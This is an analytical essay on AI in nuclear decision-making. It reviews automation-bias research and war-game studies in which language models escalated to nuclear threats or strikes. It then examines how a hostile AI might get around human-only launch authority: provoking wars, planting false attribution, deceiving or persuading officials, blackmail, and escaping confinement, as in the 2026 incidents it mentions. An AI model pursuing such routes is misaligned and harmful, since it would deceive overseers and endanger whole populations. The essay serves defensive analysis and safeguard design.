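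More accurate software may make human checking worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software errs in 10% of cases and its operators accept 20% of those errors, so 2% of cases go wrong. If better software errs in only 0.1% of cases but its operators accept 90% of its errors, 0.09% of cases go wrong. The better software is much safer overall, but its operators catch only one error in ten. They would be less likely to notice a rare fault or advice designed to mislead them.

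The aircraft test also makes the human check look stronger than it would be in a nuclear crisis, because participants could see the picture themselves, while a president reading a summary would have nothing comparable. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is hardly any research on the officers who would brief a president.

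### War games between models

Researchers have also tested the models themselves by having them make decisions for states in simulated conflicts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two influential studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented nations, in which most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Companies have since replaced the models used in both studies.

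The most widely discussed newer test is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. Each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

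| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline | Games reaching the "tactical use" level or above | Choice of all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Never, though accidents took it there twice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once |

The wins and losses leave out three games that models played against copies of themselves.

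GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline, reaching the "tactical use" level in all of its games with a deadline and 17% of those without one. In one game it held back for most of 18 turns, then on turn 19 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. An accident turned the campaign into all-out war. In about 650 choices across all the games, no model picked any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes were also poor deterrents, since opponents backed down only a quarter of the time.

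Payne reports that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use, but this is probably an overestimate because he counted every choice at or above the "tactical use" level of his scale, and one of the higher levels is only a threat of a strategic strike. Claude explained one choice of that level as "staying below actual nuclear use". The instructions also pushed the models by giving the leaders personalities and, in at least one scenario, stressing that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. He also had no human players for comparison.

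No direct replication seems to exist, but a study by Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, is a useful check. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which real state was making the decision. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between not escalating and threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times.

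Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up between 8% and 22% depending on the model. The results vary in ways that matter for anyone taking advice:

- All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.
- Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when the state was North Korea, and in about 10% when it was the United States.
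- Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear share for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT and GLM.

Nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games but chosen in under 2% of answers in Jensen's benchmark. Part of the gap arises because one figure counts whole games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games had about 31 choices each, so if every choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear, 47% of games would still contain at least one nuclear choice. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, because Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent who hit back, while Jensen's answered one question at a time. The two studies also used mostly different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later version of Payne's Claude, never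 chose nuclear use in the benchmark.

The results of these two studies show that a model's advice can depend on things that should not matter, such as which run an aide happens to look at. A model that seems restrained in tests without a deadline may behave differently with one, and a nuclear crisis usually has one. Because models differ, changing suppliers could also change the advice. Neither study shows that a model would talk a president into a nuclear war, since the models were playing leaders or answering multiple-choice questions, and no human was there to ask a follow-up question or ignore them.

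### Can a person decide without being in control?

Critics of human-in-the-loop rules argue that formal control can be empty. For example, a president might have eight minutes to respond to a briefing that puts the chance of an attack at 94%. The software that produced this figure also drew up the options, and the advisers have read the same briefing. The president can refuse to launch, but has no time to investigate, nothing to compare the figure with and no argument for refusing beyond a bad feeling. If the attack turned out to be real, the president would be the person who had ignored the warning. Whether or not the president launched, a human would have made the decision, so the Lima promise would be kept.

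Human advisers have always framed presidents' choices. The book of strike plans in the nuclear football is a form of advice, written by planners whom the president has probably never met. In 1979 Brzezinski was ready to advise retaliation after two telephone calls. So AI should be compared with a tired official relying on a few reports rather than with an ideal adviser.

Human advisers usually make different mistakes, but if they all rely on the same AI model, they will make the same ones. If three agencies each misread one crisis in ten, independently of each other, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 crises. If all three adopt a model that misreads one crisis in 50, each agency becomes five times more accurate, but the president gets unanimous wrong advice 20 times as often. The majority is wrong slightly less often, in 2% of crises instead of 2.8%, but when it is wrong, there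 is no longer a dissenter to make the president hesitate.

The better argument for AI advice is that good information prevents mistakes. Chris McGuire's case for AI in warning systems rests on this, and the Vincennes shows what can happen when people overrule a machine that is right. The argument seems strongest well before a launch decision. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggested that the best case for AI might be reducing the risk of something going wrong in peacetime or a period of heightened warning. Analysts then have hours or days to check what the software reports and can still catch mistakes. In the last ten minutes before a decision, nobody can check much, and a second independent sensor would probably help more than a more fluent summary.

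### Making refusal possible

Having the AI show its uncertainty is the easiest safeguard to adopt. There is some evidence that trained people use this information. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the public made almost no distinction. But a model's own estimate of its confidence, unlike the researchers' description, may be wrong, and there are no past nuclear wars to check it against.

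A simpler measure is to run the model several times and show every answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 30% of runs, an aide who asks once has a 30% chance of seeing that answer, while an aide who asks five times has an 83% chance of seeing it at least once. If the answers differed widely, the president would know not to rely on any of them. The president could conclude less from agreement, since Gemini was the most consistent model on the benchmark's escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

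A second brief arguing against the model's recommendation would give the president grounds to refuse. Its writers would have to use different sources and not see the model's output, because otherwise they would repeat its mistakes. The main problem is that nobody can write a careful dissent in eight minutes, so staff would have to prepare in advance arguments for waiting, and someone in the conference would have to be assigned to present them. This could become a ritual that everyone ignores, but it is inexpensive and would work just as well against human error. It is probably the most useful of these measures.

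If models were kept out of option design, they couldn't omit a choice or list the choices in a misleading order. People would write the list of options before a crisis, and software could only check it for errors, such as an aircraft that can't reach its target. The drawback is that a model might have found a less destructive option that the planners missed. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above", the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 others. Most of the alternatives they gave combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Alternatives that departed from a model's usual answer more often moved towards restraint or cooperation than towards force.

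A reasonable compromise would let models suggest options during peacetime planning, when people have months to examine the suggestions, but bar models from adding, removing or reordering options in a crisis. Commanders would also have to apply the rule to ordinary office software, because when a planner asks a chatbot to shorten a list of options, the chatbot's output determines what gets left out.

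## Whether human-only launch authority would stop a hostile AI

The safeguards discussed so far mostly guard against software that makes mistakes. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might also look for ways around them. The argument that human-only launch authority would stop such a system has four premises:

1. To use nuclear weapons, the AI must order or trigger a launch.
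2. A launch needs human acts that the AI cannot perform or forge.
3. The people who perform those acts rely on information that the AI does not control.
4. Those people stay loyal to human interests.

If all four are true, human-only launch authority denies the AI the weapons. But they would have to be true in all nine nuclear-armed states, since the AI could choose the easiest target. If each state independently had a 99% chance of holding out for some period, the chance that all nine would hold out is about 91%.

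### A war that people start themselves

An AI could cause a nuclear launch without access to the launch systems, by provoking a war between two nuclear-armed states in which their leaders order the strikes. RAND, a research organisation that helped develop American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, warned more generally in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) that AI could make nuclear war more likely without directly controlling the weapons.

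Peter W. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that he thinks no government will let a machine decide on a launch, but that AI already makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. He says fakes made with AI have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to such images or spread them online. He also recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the early Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead. Singer is writing about governments that use AI, but a hostile system could exploit the same weaknesses.

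Such a crisis could begin with a cyberattack that has no obvious culprit. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the president's senior security advisers after a global cyberattack. According to RAND's full report, they learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker was one of their main needs. In a real crisis, leaders might spend that week suspecting Russia or China, especially if the AI had planted evidence against them. The exercise can't show how easily an AI could plant such evidence, but it suggests that officials would struggle to choose a response until they knew who was responsible.

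A hostile AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war through conventional forces. CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, treats the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional weapons with nuclear risks as a separate problem from AI in nuclear command. Some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on them during a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. If targeting software listed such a satellite as a target and an officer approved it, the human-only launch rule would not apply.

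An AI that took this route would have little control over the result. Nuclear powers have come through many crises without using the weapons, and a war between them could end in a ceasefire. But human-only authority would not hinder the attempt, because people would make every decision. Being able to trace an attack quickly and talk to the other side would help more, so the new US–Chinese channel for AI incidents might do more against this danger than the Lima statement.

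### Acts that software cannot perform or forge

The premise that a launch needs human acts is much stronger, at least for American launch centres with their keys and unlock codes.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got into real computer systems without permission, sometimes from inside tests meant to confine them. None of the publicly known cases involved nuclear command, and launch networks are presumably much harder to enter. Still, it would be unwise to rely on software staying inside the network where its developers put it, so human-only launch authority has to rest on physical switches and well-guarded codes.

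Those barriers vary in strength. Stolen codes could get an order past American crews, the command rockets of Russia's Perimeter system may bypass Russian crews, and outsiders know almost nothing about North Korea's equipment. An AI that could not forge a human act might instead persuade or trick people into performing it.

### Could an AI talk people into it?

Unless somebody has kept a separate channel for the people in the launch process, an AI controls all the information they receive, and they would have to notice for themselves if it was false.

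*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on how persuasive AI can be. It reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people and about 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

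The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, each did about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. Coaching them on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a chat on a neutral subject, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

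The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Whether the claims were true made little difference. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

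This weakens the idea that a president or adviser would spot a misleading briefing unaided. A practical step is to keep AI-written briefings short and have a person deliver them, which might remove the AI's persuasive advantage over human experts. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and a hostile AI that persuasive would already be dangerous in a nuclear crisis.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. This decline is reassuring about slow changes in belief but not about a launch decision, which might come minutes after the conversation. Military staff might also use the same assistant every day, so its influence would have less time to fade.

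The study does not show that an AI could turn an officer into a traitor. Its subjects were volunteers discussing public policy in online surveys, with little at stake. Moving someone 13 points on a policy question is far easier than persuading them to help start a nuclear war. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and launch officers are trained and screened for reliability.

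The loyalty premise could fail even without betrayal. A hostile AI could pay or blackmail people, who might not know whom they were working for, or convince them that it was on their side. A leader might follow the advice of the country's own AI out of patriotism, believing it was the best protection against a rival's. In most nuclear-armed states, one leader holds launch authority, so the AI would have to win over only one person. Getting several officers to launch without a valid order would be much harder, though less so if one system advises them all.

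### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or extreme global warming, but not whether it would try. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then used the three cases to try to disprove it.

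The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the three routes to nuclear use that the team considered:

- A government could deliberately put AI into the decision chain.
- AI could deceive people who have authority over the weapons. "Soft" deception would consist of messages that make a strike seem necessary, while "hard" deception would use falsified technical data or signals.
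- AI could gain control without authorisation, most likely through computer networks and not through physical equipment.

These are better read as alternatives, close to the three ways to a launch set out at the start, though The Sociable treats them as steps that must all happen. Here too, the human-only rule and the locks do not prevent deception, and its two forms would be worse together. Soft deception would make people expect an attack, which would make a falsified signal far more convincing, as in the early-warning example.

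The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer wrote that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and spread out to target directly, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The team was more worried about the other two cases. It could not rule out extinction through a combination of pathogens, and thought a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. Even a perfect safeguard on nuclear launch would not prevent either.

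According to Scientific American, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these means: extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and the ability to carry on without human support. Launch safeguards can deny it control over one set of physical systems, but they do little to stop it from persuading people. An AI would need less to cause a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people, because it would not have to want everyone dead or be able to function afterwards.

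The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, made a related criticism in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argued that an AI could take control of humanity first and decide its fate later, and that taking control would require far fewer deaths than extinction. Its example is the Netherlands, whose nine million people surrendered in 1940 after a bombing raid on Rotterdam killed 1,150, about one in 8,000. The comparison is oversimplified, because a German army had already invaded and could occupy the country, whereas an AI would need people or machines to do that. But the main criticism is right, because a study that considers only extinction is little help in judging whether an AI could start a nuclear war or use the threat of one. The reply also points out that the RAND report treats deception and unauthorised control as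 serious risks, which the summary in Scientific American does not make clear.

### Would a hostile AI want a nuclear war?

An AI that depends on human industry for electricity, replacement chips and repairs has good reason to avoid nuclear war. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, RAND wrote that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Nuclear war would probably be worse for the AI, because it would also destroy power stations and data centres. An AI that planned ahead might even try to prevent such a war.

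This argument is strong for today's systems. It implies that a deliberate, all-out nuclear attack by AI is one of the less likely dangers, probably less likely than a war that starts from an AI's error. But the argument weakens as factories and repairs need fewer people, and it assumes that the AI cares about surviving. An AI that could achieve its goal in a week might not care what happened afterwards.

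The argument is also weaker for limited uses of nuclear weapons. An AI running on computers in one country might lose little from a war between two others. It might want only a crisis, so that frightened governments would give it more power and money, but then fail to keep the crisis from becoming a war. In Payne's simulated games, an accident turned a supposedly limited strike into all-out war. An AI that controlled even a few weapons could also threaten to use them, and people might give in because they would have more to lose than it would.

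### A reserve that people can use without AI

A second argument for human-only launch authority is that people might need to use nuclear weapons against an AI. Armed forces are giving AI a growing role in targeting and intelligence. If AI-run defences failed or turned against the people they were meant to protect, a nuclear force under purely human command would still be available. It might also deter a hostile AI from attacking.

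Human-only launch authority would not be enough to stop a hostile AI. A president could have sole authority over weapons that depended on AI for communications, target data or maintenance, and a hostile system could then block a launch order even though it could not give one. The reserve's crews would therefore have to be able to receive and carry out orders without AI, and to practise doing so. The old requirement that weapons "always" work when properly ordered was meant to hold even if a foreign enemy tried to cut off the leaders, and here it would have to hold against an AI trying to do the same.

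Deterrence also requires something that the AI values and people can destroy. The table lists some candidates.

| Possible target | What people could do | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few known data centres | Bomb them or cut their power | Copies of the AI may be running elsewhere |
| Electronics and power over a wide area | Detonate nuclear weapons high above it | Hospitals, water supplies and human defences could lose power too |
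| A government working with the AI | Threaten its leaders and territory | Many people would die, and the AI might not care |

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the second of these. A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse from one detonation is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 (150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km²).

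That is about 4% of the 3,700 or so warheads in the American arsenal, so their number is not the main problem. Vermeer sets four conditions for the attack to make sense, and each is doubtful:

- The pulse would have to damage the right equipment. Metal siding on a windowless building can weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded.
- Enough weapons of a suitable design would have to be available, with the means to deliver them.
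- The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or stored copies might recover faster than a society without electricity.
- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, although the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

Vermeer concludes that the option is highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances. It may be even weaker as a deterrent, because an AI could reasonably doubt that people would do this to themselves.

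Conventional forces are better suited than nuclear ones to the most promising target, a data centre, because bombs or engineers with cutting equipment could disable it while killing far fewer people. Vermeer left strikes on power and computing sites out of his paper because they would be hard to carry out worldwide, but that matters only once the AI has spread. The reserve argument therefore supports keeping some conventional forces that people can command without AI more strongly than it supports keeping nuclear ones.

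A nuclear reserve makes more sense against a human enemy. If a hostile state's AI disabled a country's conventional defences, that state's leaders would still value their lives and cities, and weapons the AI could not reach would still deter them. This is a good reason to protect the ability to launch, but it does not require a larger arsenal. Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, recommends fewer nuclear weapons to reduce the risk of extinction from any cause.

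### When rivals hand over more

In a crisis, leaders may feel they have to give AI a larger role because their rivals have done so. The strength of this pressure depends on the task. In conventional war, an enemy whose software finds targets in minutes could destroy the other side's forces while its officers were still checking a target list. The US commission on AI that reported in 2021, which the Arms Control Association quotes, expected AI to automate some of the steps between sensor and weapon that now pass through a series of people. A state that kept people in all of those steps would be at a real disadvantage.

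The narrow rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons is likely to survive an arms race better than most restrictions on military AI. If a rival let software launch its missiles, a state whose submarines would survive an attack could still retaliate, so it would gain little by doing the same. Leaders also rarely want to share the launch decision. In AI Frontiers, Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. A state with a small force that a first strike might destroy would be under more pressure to break the rule.

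The pressure is much stronger on the stages before the decision. Singer says hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre around defences and sensors, could cut the time available from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. He notes that people under stress tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the early days and were later dropped. A government short of time might hand these stages to software, which the Lima promise allows.

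Governments might also react to automation that does not exist. Since nobody can inspect a rival's software, a state could automate more of its own system because of a rumour, much as Americans once armed against an imaginary missile gap. An AI that wrote intelligence assessments could encourage this by overstating how much the rival had automated, and so gain a larger role without hacking any system.

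A government would have to decide in peacetime which warning and planning tasks must stay with people, and build its equipment accordingly. During a crisis, it might take only a few minutes to switch off the step in which an officer confirms the software's findings.
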